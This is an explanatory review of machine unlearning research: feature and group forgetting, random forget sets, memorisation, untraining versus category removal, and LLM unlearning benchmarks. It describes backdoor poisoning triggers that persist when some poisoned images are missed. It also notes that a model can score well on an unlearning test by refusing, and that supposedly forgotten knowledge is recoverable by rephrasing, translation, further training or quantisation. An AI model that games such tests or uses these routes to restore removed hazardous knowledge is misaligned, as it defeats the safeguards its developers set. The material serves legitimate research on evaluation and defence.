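"Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels" removed personal names from a spam filter trained on about 27,000 emails, and web addresses from a detector of malicious Android apps. For a model that predicts income from census data, it replaced the marital status, sex and race of randomly selected people with zeros. A second version of its method, which also takes into account how the error curves around the current weights, has a mathematical guarantee for simple models like these. With the guarantee's parameters set to ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this version's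 accuracy stayed close to a retrained model's for up to 60 changed features.

The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, so Warnecke and colleagues tested one directly. They added a sentence containing an invented telephone number to *Alice in Wonderland* many times and trained a small language model on the text. The model learned to complete the sentence with that number. Replacing the digits with ordinary words from the book and updating the weights made the number too improbable to extract. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected text often left it extractable.

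Removing a feature from a photograph is harder than overwriting a column in a table. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider features such as age, gender and skin colour in *Don't Forget Too Much*. Every face has an age and a skin colour, so deleting all the images with either feature would delete the whole dataset. Group-wise forgetting can only remove images with a particular value of a feature, such as portraits of people over 60.

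Xu and colleagues instead train a network to mask the unwanted feature in each image. They train an opposing network to recover the feature from the masked image, while the original model must still be able to do its task. Once the masks prevent recovery without ruining the task, they fine-tune the original model on the masked images. They also warn that the usual accuracy and membership tests don't suit feature unlearning. Membership inference doesn't suit it because every image is still meant to be part of the training data, so there are no deleted examples to detect.

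Feature unlearning can also leave information about the feature behind. A census record with no entry for sex may still describe the person as a wife, and a model can learn the person's sex from that.

In a third kind of deletion, the forget set comes mostly from one demographic group because members of that group made most of the deletion requests. If most of the requesters are young, for example, the aim is to remove their records, not to make the model forget young people in general.

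### Who supplies the group labels

Class-wise forgetting needs only the labels that the model trained on, but group-wise forgetting needs a second set of labels that someone has to provide. These are easier to get in benchmarks than in practice. CIFAR-100 comes with both broad and fine labels, CelebA identifies the people in its photographs, and researchers who plant a trigger know which images they changed. The owner of a model that someone else has attacked would first have to find the poisoned images. *NOVO* points out that some earlier methods implicitly assume that the subclass label is known during unlearning, at least for the forget set.

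Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when the labels cover only part of the group to be forgotten. In their earlier test, the request was to forget boys and girls, and the retrained model's accuracy on them was 88.22%. In a second test, the request was to forget all people, but the unlearning method again received only the images of boys and girls. The retrained model for this test had seen no people, so the target accuracy was zero.

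Fine-tuning left accuracy on people at 82.62%. This is unsurprising, since the data it treated as retained still included babies, men and women, so the model kept learning to recognise them. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 6.00%, which was about right for this request. But it had also reduced accuracy to 6.78% in the first test, which was badly wrong because the target there was 88.22%. Both tests started from the same model and supplied the same images to forget, so the images could not have shown which request was being made.

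Zhu and colleagues propose a method, TARF, for finding the missing members. It applies gradient ascent to the supplied images and checks which other training images the model then gets worse at. It treats these as part of the group and leaves them out of the later training. In the second test, TARF reduced accuracy on people to zero. In the main experiments, however, it relied on class labels to select the additional images.

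For data without group labels, Xu and colleagues train one layer of the network to separate different visual patterns, such as parts of a face. They then filter the unwanted pattern out of the images and fine-tune the model on the filtered images. This avoids labelling every image, but someone still has to decide which pattern corresponds to the feature in the request.

Wrong labels are harder to notice than missing ones because they can also spoil the reference model. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 portraits with glasses and the annotators overlook 100 of them. Those 100 stay in the retain set, so the retrained model is trained on them. An unlearned model could match it perfectly while both still retain information about glasses. Zhu and colleagues could measure the effect of incomplete labels only because they had the complete labels and used them to build the reference model. The opposite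 mistake, marking people without glasses as wearing them, removes data that nobody asked to remove, and the retrained model would show the same loss.

Careful annotation reduces both errors, but it can conflict with the reason for the deletion. To make a model forget every portrait of people with a certain skin colour, someone must first record the skin colour of everyone in the dataset, including people who never agreed to that.

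## The argument against random forget sets

Random forgetting avoids the labelling problem, because a random draw requires no knowledge of the examples. Seo and colleagues nevertheless left it out of their main experiments and gave their reasons in a short appendix. Their argument has three steps:

- Premise 1: A random sample of the training data provides no meaningful information beyond what the remaining data provides, so there is nothing to remove.
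- Premise 2: When a user asks a model to forget a random subset, it is unclear whether the user means those particular examples or the whole class or subclass they belong to.
- Premise 3: A meaningful forget set therefore has something in common, such as a class, a subclass or a group.

Later sections discuss premise 2, which is about how to interpret a request, and premise 3, which is about what people request. Premise 1 is about what a model learns from its data, so theory and experiments can test it directly.

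Seo and colleagues support premise 1 with a thought experiment in which a model trained on old data is trained further on new data from the same distribution. The new data resembles the old, so the model's decision boundary hardly moves. Unlearning the new data reverses this step, so it should "rarely impact the model parameters".

### Scope of the claim

Seo and colleagues use this argument to limit the scope of their own work. They do not claim that classes and groups cover most deletion requests. That stronger claim could be false even if premise 1 were true, since people can ask for the deletion of records from which the model learned nothing.

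*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the stronger claim. It describes forgetting classes as important for applications such as face recognition, backdoor defence and semantic segmentation (labelling each pixel of an image). But class forgetting can be important for these applications without covering most requests.

Other papers describe what researchers study, which is weak evidence about what people request. Li and colleagues call class-wise forgetting the most popular scenario in the literature and warn that the emphasis on it may overlook harder ones, but Seo and colleagues say that most existing work has used random samples. *FUNU* (2025), which proposes a way to skip unnecessary unlearning, describes both random removal and class removal as common in practice. If that is right, it counts against the stronger claim. None of these papers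 says that classes and groups account for most real requests.

### The theory of random forget sets

The best support for premise 1 is a short proof by Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* Suppose that the training examples are independent draws from a large population, P. Someone chooses at random which examples to retain, without looking at them, and trains a model on those alone. The model depends only on the retained examples, so the forgotten ones are as new to it as any other draws from P. Its expected error on the forget set is therefore its error on the population:

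E[L(D_f; θ_r) | D_r] = E_{z∼P}[ℓ(θ_r; z)].

Here θ_r is the retrained model, ℓ is its error on one example, and L is its average error on a set. The same equation holds for accuracy, which explains why the retrained model in the first CIFAR-10 table did about as well on its random forget set as on the test set. Wu and colleagues conclude that low forget accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful random deletion.

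An expected value still leaves room for chance. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, limit how far the retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set, Acc_f, can stray from its accuracy on the population, Acc_t:

Pr(|Acc_t − Acc_f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2 |D_f| t²),

where |D_f| is the number of forgotten examples. With 5,000 of them, the probability of a gap of three percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 4,000. With 500, the limit rises to 81%. For a single example, the formula gives a value above 1 for any gap smaller than about 59 points, so it provides no information. The theory that supports premise 1 for a large sample is almost silent about one person's photograph.

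A method that deliberately raises the error on a large random forget set can't raise it much without also raising the error on the test set, because both sets are samples of the same population. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried gradient ascent on just ten random CIFAR-10 images and compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Some runs appeared to succeed without breaking the model, but reproducing this in practice would require knowing the right learning rate and when to stop.

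Seo and colleagues also make a claim about the model's weights, and Wu and colleagues provide a formula that helps to assess it. If retraining ends close to the original model, it changes the weights by approximately

d ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) · H⁻¹ g_f.

In this formula, ρ is the forget set's share of the training data and H describes how the error on the retain set curves around the original weights. The vector g_f is the gradient of the average error on the forget set, the direction in which a change of weights would raise that error fastest. At the end of the original training, the gradients of the two sets cancel out:

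(1 − ρ) g_r + ρ g_f = 0,

where g_r is the gradient for the retain set. If the two sets were perfectly alike, g_r and g_f would be equal. Both would then have to be zero, so d would be zero too and retraining would leave the weights where they were.

This is an exact form of premise 1, but two real samples are never perfectly alike, so the change is small rather than zero. The formula also assumes that the retrained model stays near the original, which is doubtful for a network retrained from new random weights. Even a small change in the weights may change the model's answer for one unusual image.

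### Easy to remove is not the same as nothing to remove

In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) study how much data a method can delete within fixed limits on error and computation. They distinguish between forget data that comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data and forget data that may differ from it in any way.

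Allouah and colleagues prove that a simple method can delete a constant fraction of the dataset, however many weights the model has, if the deleted data come from the same distribution as the retained data. The method continues training the model on only the retained data, then adds random noise to the weights. When the deleted data come from a different distribution, deleting even one example this way can take longer than retraining. They therefore propose a more robust training method that makes later deletions faster.

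This does not prove premise 1, because even the easy case requires an update and added noise. Allouah and colleagues call the approach closest to doing nothing "lazy". It trains the model with differential privacy, which limits the effect of each record, and then ignores deletion requests. This satisfies their definition of unlearning, but the number of deletions it is known to allow is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. All else being equal, that means a tenth as many deletions for a model with 100 times as many weights.

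The privacy guarantee also weakens as deletion requests accumulate. Triantafillou and colleagues note that, by the standard calculation, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. With ε = 0.1, deleting 5,000 images gives a value of 500, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Most image classifiers in unlearning experiments are trained without such a guarantee.

Allouah and colleagues also draw a different distinction from the one Seo and colleagues need. The easy case in Allouah and colleagues' theory includes any subset of the original sample, even one an adversary picks. All the airplanes in CIFAR-10 are such a subset, so the theory doesn't separate random samples from classes. It also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point, which isn't true of deep networks in general.

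### Results from retrained models

Experiments with deep networks mostly agree with the theory about averages. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models retrained without a random sample of the training data, converted from error where necessary. Three of the results come from Di and colleagues and one from *Challenging Forgets* (2024), which compares random forget sets with deliberately difficult ones.

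| Dataset and share removed | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 99.98 | 70.53 | 70.51 | Di and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 100.00 | 91.93 | 91.61 | Di and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 99.96 | 94.15 | 93.17 | *Challenging Forgets* |
| 20 Newsgroups, 10% | 100.00 | 92.63 | 85.24 | Di and colleagues |

On CIFAR-100, the retrained model mislabelled 29.47% of the forget set and 29.49% of the test images. Such close agreement is partly luck, since both figures have standard deviations of more than one percentage point, but the theory predicts that they will be similar.

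20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups, is an exception. Its gap of more than seven points is too large to be due to chance. A likely explanation is that the usual test set contains later messages than the training set, so the two don't come from quite the same population. Test accuracy is a good target for a random forget set only when the test set resembles the training data.

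Di and colleagues also ran an attack that tries to distinguish forget images from test images by the model's outputs. On CIFAR-10 models retrained without a random tenth of the data, the attack was right 50.69% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the forget set was a whole class, it was right 99.23% of the time, because the test set no longer contained that class and the attack only had to tell it from the other nine. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that retraining failed.

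So far, this favours premise 1, but the retain accuracy in the table is evidence against it. The retrained CIFAR-100 model correctly labelled almost all the images it had trained on, compared with about 70.5% of those it hadn't. If the 5,000 forgotten images had stayed in the training set, the model would presumably have labelled almost all of them correctly too. So roughly 1,470 of them get the correct label only if the model trains on them.

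The exact number depends on the model. One method in the same experiment had a forget accuracy of 99.99% and a test accuracy of 78.26%, so it had hardly changed the model's answers on the forget set. This suggests that training on an image adds about 22 points rather than 29. Either figure conflicts with the thought experiment, in which new data behaves like old data, because a model on CIFAR-100 gets nearly all the old images right but misses between two and three in ten of the new ones.

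Membership inference detects the same difference. The attack classified 53.50% of the forget images as unseen for the retrained CIFAR-100 model, but only 10.59% for the fine-tuned model, which still labelled 97.45% of those images correctly.

Jeon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a model's internal features. They expect the original model's features to contain more information about the correct labels of the forget set, because only that model learned to connect those images with those labels. For class-wise forgetting, they usually measure how well the features separate the forgotten class from the rest. That makes little sense for a random sample, so for random forgetting they measure how much information the features of the forgotten images contain about each image's class.

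### The memorisation score

An average gain of 22 or 29 points could mean that every image is somewhat more likely to be labeled correctly when the model trains on it, or that training makes a very large difference to a few images and none to most. These possibilities have different implications for privacy, and distinguishing between them requires a measure for individual examples.

Vitaly Feldman proposed one in 2020, and Triantafillou and colleagues use it to explain what unlearning has to remove. For a training procedure A, a dataset D and an example x_i with label y_i, the memorisation score is

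mem(A, D, i) = Pr_{f∼A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] − Pr_{f∼A(D∖{x_i})}[f(x_i) = y_i].

The first probability is the chance that a model f gives the example its recorded label after training on the whole dataset, and the second is the same chance after training without that example. To estimate the score directly, one could train 100 models with the example and 100 without it. If 98 of the first group and 95 of the second give the recorded label, the estimated score is 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03.

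Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate a high score with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A network can learn this label if the picture is in its training set but is unlikely to predict it otherwise, so the score is close to 1. Correctly labelled but atypical examples also tend to have high scores, because the model can learn little about them from the rest of the data.

Mislabelled examples are an awkward case for premise 1. In their appendix, Seo and colleagues mention label noise and the black patch of a backdoor attack as features that forget examples can share and that make them worth unlearning. But if 2% of a dataset has wrong labels, about 2% of a random sample does too, so the sample contains examples that, by their account, can be worth removing.

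A record's memorisation score also depends on the other examples in the dataset, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, emphasises. The only photograph of a rare bird may have a high score. If the dataset contained 50 similar photographs, each would have a low score, because the model could learn to recognise the bird from the other 49.

Individual scores therefore can't simply be used to predict the effect of deleting many examples together. A typical airplane in CIFAR-10 presumably has a score near zero, since thousands of other airplanes remain when it is deleted. Yet deleting all 5,000 airplanes reduces the model's accuracy on them to zero. This part of the contrast that Seo and colleagues draw is sound. The remaining members of a class help the model classify a deleted one. Deleting the whole class removes that help, whereas deleting a random sample leaves most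 of it in place.

### A numerical example

Suppose a random forget set contains 1,000 records, of which 970 are typical and 30 are atypical. Those 30 could account for nearly all of the set's influence on the model.

| Records | Number | Chance of correct label if trained on | Chance if left out | Memorisation score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 970 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.94 |
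| Atypical | 30 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 27.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 28.94 |

The atypical records make up 3% of the forget set but account for 93% of the total score. Adding the scores assumes that the records don't support one another, which is reasonable if they are a small random part of a large dataset. If 3% of the test set is atypical in the same way, the retrained model is 97.1% accurate on both the forget set and the test set. The theory requires this match, which occurs even though the original model had memorised 30 of the records in the forget set.

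The original model labels 100% of the forget set correctly and the retrained model 97.1%, a difference of 2.9 points. For an atypical record, the difference is 90 points, so an evaluator who looked only at averages might wrongly conclude that there was little to remove.

Now consider a simple membership attack that guesses "trained on" whenever the model gives the correct label, and "not trained on" otherwise. If half of the models it sees were trained on the record, the probability that it guesses right is

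½ · Pr(correct if trained on) + ½ · Pr(wrong if left out) = (1 + mem)/2.

In the example, the attack is right 50.1% of the time for a typical record and 95% of the time for an atypical one. Over the whole forget set it is right 51.4% of the time, which looks harmless. Real attacks also use the model's confidence and can do better, but their averages can hide highly exposed records in the same way. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Di and colleagues, the attack's accuracy was 54.05% after fine-tuning and 55.04% after gradient ascent. We can't tell from these averages whether every image is slightly exposed or a few are exposed almost completely.

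Privacy law makes the result for each record important because the right to erasure belongs to each person separately. Someone whose record is one of the 30 gains nothing from the other 970 being safe. That person may also need privacy more than most, for example if the record is atypical because it describes a rare disease. Triantafillou and colleagues accordingly classify deletion for user privacy as the removal of specific examples.

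### Why researchers disagree about difficulty

If random samples contained nothing to remove, they should be the easiest forget sets, but papers disagree on whether they are. *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (2024) describes them as "almost trivial to unlearn" because the model's predictions on them won't change much. He and colleagues find random subsets more challenging than whole classes or subclasses. They say this is because the forgotten examples are unconnected to one another but closely connected to the retained ones.

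Evidence from other papers supports the view of He and colleagues. *CoUn* (2025) found that every method it tested, even plain fine-tuning, came close to the retrained model when the forget set was all the trucks in CIFAR-10, so most of its experiments use random forgetting instead. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation based on internal features. After retraining, the features of a forgotten class tend to differ from those of the remaining data, while the features of individually chosen examples may overlap substantially with them. Such overlap leaves a method no clear region of the feature space to target.

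The two views are compatible if the model's answers need almost no change for most of a random sample and a lot of change for a few records. Leaving the model alone is then nearly correct on average, and doing better is hard because a method has to change the model's answers for those few records without disturbing similar retained examples. *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* notes that the examples most exposed to membership attacks lie in the tail of the distribution and behave differently from random ones.

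Unequal influence would also explain why results can depend on which random sample researchers draw. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with five random selections and found that the same method performed very differently across them. The ranking of methods could also reverse. NPO, a more restrained version of gradient ascent, did better than GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained data, on most selections but not all. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) also found behaviour on specially chosen forget sets that does not appear on random ones.

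### Checking each record

Some requests need no unlearning, and two papers try to identify them. *When unlearning is free* (2025) estimates the influence of individual training examples to leave out those that hardly matter. On CIFAR-10, the estimates for the least influential examples cluster around zero. On CIFAR-100, they are more spread out and reach larger values, so a rule that is safe for one dataset may not be safe for the other.

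*FUNU* compares each example in a deletion request with the data that will remain. If similar examples remain, the model would probably have learned the same thing without that example, so the filter skips unlearning it. The filter can skip fewer examples when the request covers a whole class, because an example's closest neighbours usually belong to the same class and are deleted too. *FUNU* criticises earlier filters for needing a manually chosen cut-off. With one of them, lowering the cut-off by 0.01 reduces the proportion of requests that still need unlearning by about 20%.

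*Challenging Forgets* includes a forget set for which the filter's logic seems right, a 1% subset of CIFAR-10 selected to make unlearning as hard as possible. The retrained model labelled every one of these images correctly, and the membership attack classified them all as training data, so by the retrained model's outputs there was nothing to remove. With a random 1%, the retrained model mislabelled 5.85% of the images. "Nothing to remove" therefore describes a selected set of easy images better than a random sample.

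### What remains of premise 1

Triantafillou and colleagues describe a second quantity, cross-influence, that helps to separate what is right in premise 1 from what is wrong. It has the same form as the memorisation score but measures the effect of training on example i on the model's answer for a different example, j:

xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr_{f∼A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] − Pr_{f∼A(D∖{x_i})}[f(x_j) = y_j].

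Seo and colleagues make a good argument about cross-influence. When a dataset is large, most of what a small random sample teaches a model about other images can also be learned from the remaining data, so Premise 1 holds for the distribution. They are wrong to conclude that there is no information to remove. Premise 1 fails for the single record because an example can have a high memorisation score and almost no effect on any other example.

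Random forgetting is thus a legitimate test and would be useful even if premise 1 were entirely true. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that a good method shouldn't harm the model, whichever forget set it receives, including a random one. A method that badly damages a model when there is little to remove has failed, and testing on a random sample is an easy way to detect that failure.

Testing whether the method has removed the memorised records requires different measures. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) treats forget accuracy as inapplicable to random samples and uses membership inference instead, with the retrained model's score as the most reliable target. This is better than aiming for low accuracy, but in the numerical example, averaging attack accuracy over all 1,000 records would still hide the results for the 30 memorised ones. Reporting results separately for the most exposed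 records would reveal them.

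## Deleting listed examples or deleting a category

Premise 2 is that a request to forget a random subset is ambiguous, because the user might mean only those examples or the categories they belong to. The premise doesn't fit the random forget sets in most experiments, where only the first reading makes sense. A random tenth of CIFAR-10 contains about 500 images from each of the ten classes, so forgetting every class in the sample would mean forgetting the whole dataset.

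Small or one-sided requests are more ambiguous. Someone who submits 100 pictures of airplanes might want the model to forget those pictures, all airplanes, or everything that flies. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these are different tasks and that researchers have confused them by calling them all "unlearning". They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples, and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour the examples represent. Since most papers use "unlearning" for both, "category removal" is a less confusing name for the broader task.

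### Two reference models

Let A(D) be the random model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and let S be the listed examples. An unlearning method U receives the original model, S and D. It untrains S if

U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D ∖ S),

where ≈ means that the two distributions of models are hard to tell apart, for example in the (ε, δ) sense. This is the standard definition of unlearning.

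For category removal, let S_full be all the examples in D that show a behaviour or concept B. The listed examples S are some or all of these. The method removes B if

U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D ∖ S_full).

Both definitions give the method the same inputs but a different model to match. In category removal, the method has to generalise from the listed examples to the unlisted ones, much as ordinary learning generalises from training examples to new cases.

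In the CIFAR-10 results of Golatkar and colleagues, the target accuracy for 100 images of one class was 80.7% if only those images were to be forgotten and zero if the whole class was. Suppose a method receives the same 100 images as S and lowers the model's accuracy on them to 80%. This is almost exactly right for untraining, but it fails as category removal because the model still recognises the class.

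Membership inference can mislead in the same way. An attack may find no trace of the 100 listed images, which is good evidence of untraining. But the same attack might still detect that the other 4,900 images of the class were in the training data, which Triantafillou and colleagues would take as evidence that the category remains. They therefore consider a membership attack on the forget set alone inappropriate when the goal is to remove a dangerous behaviour.

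Untraining can also affect examples in the same forget set differently. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a request to delete two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. The remaining data contains many circles but few stars, so the retrained model still recognises the deleted circles but gets the deleted star wrong. Removing the category "circle or star" would make the model fail on all circles and stars, including those not listed in the request.

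The expected outcome of untraining depends on memorisation and cross-influence. If the listed examples have little effect on the model's answers, for themselves or for other examples, untraining leaves the model as it is. If they affect only their own answers, the model gets them wrong after untraining but is otherwise unchanged. If they also affect other answers, those get worse too. Removing a category always requires changing the model, unless it never learned the category. Even a model trained with differential privacy would need a large change to lose a concept it learned from thousands of records.

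### When the two tasks coincide

Triantafillou and colleagues note that untraining S and removing B are the same task when S contains every training example of B. In that case, S = S_full, and both definitions have the same reference model.

In the standard class-wise forgetting test, the method receives every training image in the class. The evaluator doesn't have to choose between deleting the listed images and deleting the category, and the method doesn't have to infer which unlisted images belong to it. This makes the task unambiguous, but the result can't show whether the method would generalise from an incomplete list. A method that removes only the images it receives could get the same score as one that can also find and remove the rest of the category.

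Whether the list is complete also depends on the category. In the two tests by Zhu and colleagues, the same images of boys and girls were a complete list for one request but only part of the category "people" for the other. To match both targets, a method would need more information, such as the name of the category.

Premise 2 is right that a list of examples doesn't determine which category the user has in mind. But the boys and girls share an obvious feature, which makes them the kind of forget set that Seo and colleagues recommend. Choosing a meaningful group leaves the ambiguity in place and may even create it, because the shared feature suggests a wider category. Stating the reference model removes the ambiguity. If the request is to delete 100 named files, the reference is a model trained without those files, whether or not they have anything in common.

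Triantafillou and colleagues reject the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" because they could describe either a method's input or its outcome. A method that receives individual data points can end up removing nothing, only those points, or an entire concept, and it is unclear which of these results "data unlearning" covers.

### When part of the category is missing

Outside benchmarks, the list of examples to delete is often incomplete. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, consider a developer who discovers after training that someone has tampered with the data. Checking every example is impractical, so the developer checks a random sample and finds only some of the bad ones. The aim is to repair the model even though the other bad examples remain unidentified.

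The experiments used two kinds of tampering. Poisoning turned 0.3% of an image's pixels white in the bottom right corner, about three pixels in a CIFAR image, and changed the image's label to class zero. Class confusion gave half of the images in each of two similar classes the other class's label, using cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. The cat and dog test changed 10% of the training data, and the others changed 1%. The unlearning methods then received between 10% and 100% of the altered images. Success meant correctly labeling new images with the white pixels, or new images of the two confused classes.

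Even when the developer knew 80% of the poisoned images, retraining without those images was not enough to repair the damage. In the CIFAR-10 poisoning test, this meant removing 400 of the 500 poisoned images. The other 100 made up only 0.2% of the 49,600 images in the retain set, but the retrained model still learned the attack from them. Most approximate methods also failed, as expected, because they are designed to imitate retraining.

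The correct reference model for this task is therefore one retrained without any of the altered images, rather than the usual one. The researchers could train it only because they had altered the images themselves. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the task becomes harder as the developer identifies a smaller fraction of the bad data.

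SSD, the weight-shrinking method of Foster and colleagues, did much better on the poisoned images. It removed the attack when given only 10% of them, although accuracy on ordinary test images fell significantly. It failed completely on class confusion. No method that Goel and colleagues tested succeeded at both tasks.

A developer could instead use the known bad images to search for the others. Goel and colleagues expect this to work when the tampering is easy to detect, the data is simple and the known set is large. Learning theory suggests that the search may be impossible when few examples are known and the changes are well hidden. In their poisoning tests, Goel and colleagues supplied at most 500 examples, each an image described by 3,072 numbers.

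Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why missing examples matter more in some tasks than in others. Besides the discovery rate, which is the share of the bad data that the developer has found, they consider its regularity, or how much the bad examples resemble one another. They compared three tasks at discovery rates from 10% to 100%:

- Random wrong labels have low regularity. If the developer misses some of these, the retrained model may learn the wrong labels for those images, but the damage doesn't spread to others.
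- Labels swapped between two classes have medium regularity.
- A poison trigger has high regularity. A few missed images are enough to teach the model the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label, which it then applies to every image with the trigger.

Retraining therefore got worse more suddenly as regularity increased. Other methods had the opposite weakness. Potion, a successor to SSD, worked well on the trigger but failed on less regular data. Schoepf and colleagues think this is because Potion is based on the assumption that a small part of the network stores the information to be forgotten. That is plausible for a trigger but not for thousands of unrelated labelling errors.

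Their own method, REM, adds new neurons to the network. It first removes as much of the corruption as it can from the original neurons without using the retain set. It then trains on the retained data, which still includes the undiscovered bad examples, and directs the influence of those examples into the new neurons. Finally, it switches the new neurons off. REM was the only method compared that performed well at every combination of regularity and discovery rate.

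Schoepf and colleagues classify forgetting a class as a high-regularity task and forgetting a random subset as a low-regularity one. The standard class-wise test combines high regularity with a complete list of the class's members. If the list were incomplete, the regularity would make the missing members more damaging. A method that succeeds in the standard test might not cope with an incomplete list, and retraining, which is perfect by definition in that test, could be one of the worst options.

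The comparison with poisoning has limits, since a few white pixels are much easier to learn than the appearance of an airplane. A model might learn a trigger from 100 images and still recognise few airplanes after training on 100 of them. Some recent work directly examines how much of a category must be deleted before the model stops recognising it.

### Deleting part of a category on purpose

*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2026) is based on the observation that a small part of a category often accounts for most of its statistical influence. Deleting the whole category can take a lot of computation, and deleting a random part of it is inefficient. The paper therefore studies which examples to delete so that the remaining data is far from the unwanted category and close to the data worth keeping.

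Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted data, p₂ that of the wanted data, and p the distribution after deletion. The two requirements are

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution describes data from another and is zero when the two are identical. A larger α means more thorough removal, and a smaller ε means better preservation.

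For bell curves of equal width, the best possible compromise has an exact formula. If α is at least KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), the smallest achievable ε is

ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))².

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with the unwanted data centred at 0 and the wanted data at 2. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their centres, so KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = 2. An edited distribution identical to the wanted one gives α = 2 and ε = 0. Moving its centre to 3 increases α to 4.5, but ε rises to 0.5 because the edited distribution no longer matches the wanted data.

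The selection rule is to delete the unwanted examples that lie farthest from the average of the wanted data. In the example, these are the ones well below 0, which pull the combined average away from 2 the most. Unwanted examples near 2 can stay because they look like wanted data. For images, the distances are between a network's internal features, and for text they are between weighted word counts. Some versions also take into account how typical an example is of the unwanted data.

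An early version of the paper reported 15 to 72% fewer deletions than random removal for the same effect. The 72% comes from artificial bell-curve data in which the two distributions are close together, where the theory predicts the largest advantage. On real text and images, the reduction was 15 to 38%. The later version reports 15 to 82% fewer deletions than removing the whole category, so the two ranges are not comparable.

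One of the test categories was cats in CIFAR-10. Deleting a selected half of the cat images and retraining halved the model's accuracy on cats, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at about 82%. When images were deleted at random, it took 1.6 times as many, or about 80% of the cat images, to get the same effect. So if a developer tried to delete every cat image but missed a random fifth of them, the retrained model would still recognise cats about half as well as before.

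Halving accuracy is also a much weaker goal than matching a model that never saw a cat, since that model would have zero accuracy on cats. In the toxic comment experiment, the unwanted data was every comment containing any of five common swear words, 8.6% of the training set. The retrained classifier still caught about 88% of such comments until at least 80% of them were removed from its training data.

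Pandey and Kulkarni replaced the divergences with a more general measure in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026). Imagine someone who sees a sample and has to decide whether it came from distribution P or Q. The trade-off function T(P, Q) gives, for each permitted rate of wrongly rejecting P, the lowest possible rate of wrongly accepting it. Low values mean that the distributions are easy to tell apart. The two requirements become

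T(p, p₁) ≤ f_d and T(p, p₂) ≥ f_c,

where the developer chooses the limits f_d for deletion and f_c for conservation. A natural choice is to compare with bell curves. For example, the edited data should be at least as easy to distinguish from the unwanted data as two standard bell curves whose centres are 2 apart.

Any edited dataset that meets these conditions also meets the divergence conditions for corresponding values of α and ε, so the new definition includes the old one. Pandey and Kulkarni also prove that random and selective deletion both fall short of the theoretical optimum. For one-dimensional bell curves that are far apart, selective deletion comes closer.

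Distributional unlearning doesn't solve the problem of incomplete lists, because Pandey and Kulkarni assume that an earlier process has already identified samples of both the wanted and the unwanted data. The method is also unsuitable for untraining, because it deliberately keeps some unwanted examples. If someone asked for one of the remaining cat photographs to be deleted, reducing the model's accuracy on cats doesn't fulfil that request.

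### Categories in language models

For a labelled image dataset, S_full can at least be written down. The training text of a language model usually has no label for "about this author" or "useful for making a weapon", and relevant passages may be scattered across millions of documents. Pandey and Kulkarni cite evidence that language models can reproduce a memorised passage even after its source document is deleted, because overlapping text remains elsewhere.

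Benchmarks handle this in different ways. *Position*, which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, compares four of them.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes, using the probabilities of right and wrong answers |
| MUSE | Designated text and the knowledge in it | Only for privacy leakage; otherwise lower scores count as better |
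| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No; lower accuracy counts as success |

TOFU has a complete list because its authors are fictional, so a model can't have read about them anywhere else. But the facts about different authors are not independent. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, took a model released before TOFU and trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly, presumably because the invented biographies follow patterns that help a model guess. A retrained model that has never seen the forgotten authors could therefore do better on questions about them than a model that has seen no TOFU authors at all, and a method that reduces accuracy to chance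 would reduce it too much.

Some later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to give the original answer as forgetting. *Position* objects that a model can then get a perfect score by refusing to answer, even though a retrained model might get some of the questions right. A refusal also doesn't show that the information is gone. Researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by rephrasing the question, asking in another language, training the model a little more, or storing its weights at lower precision.

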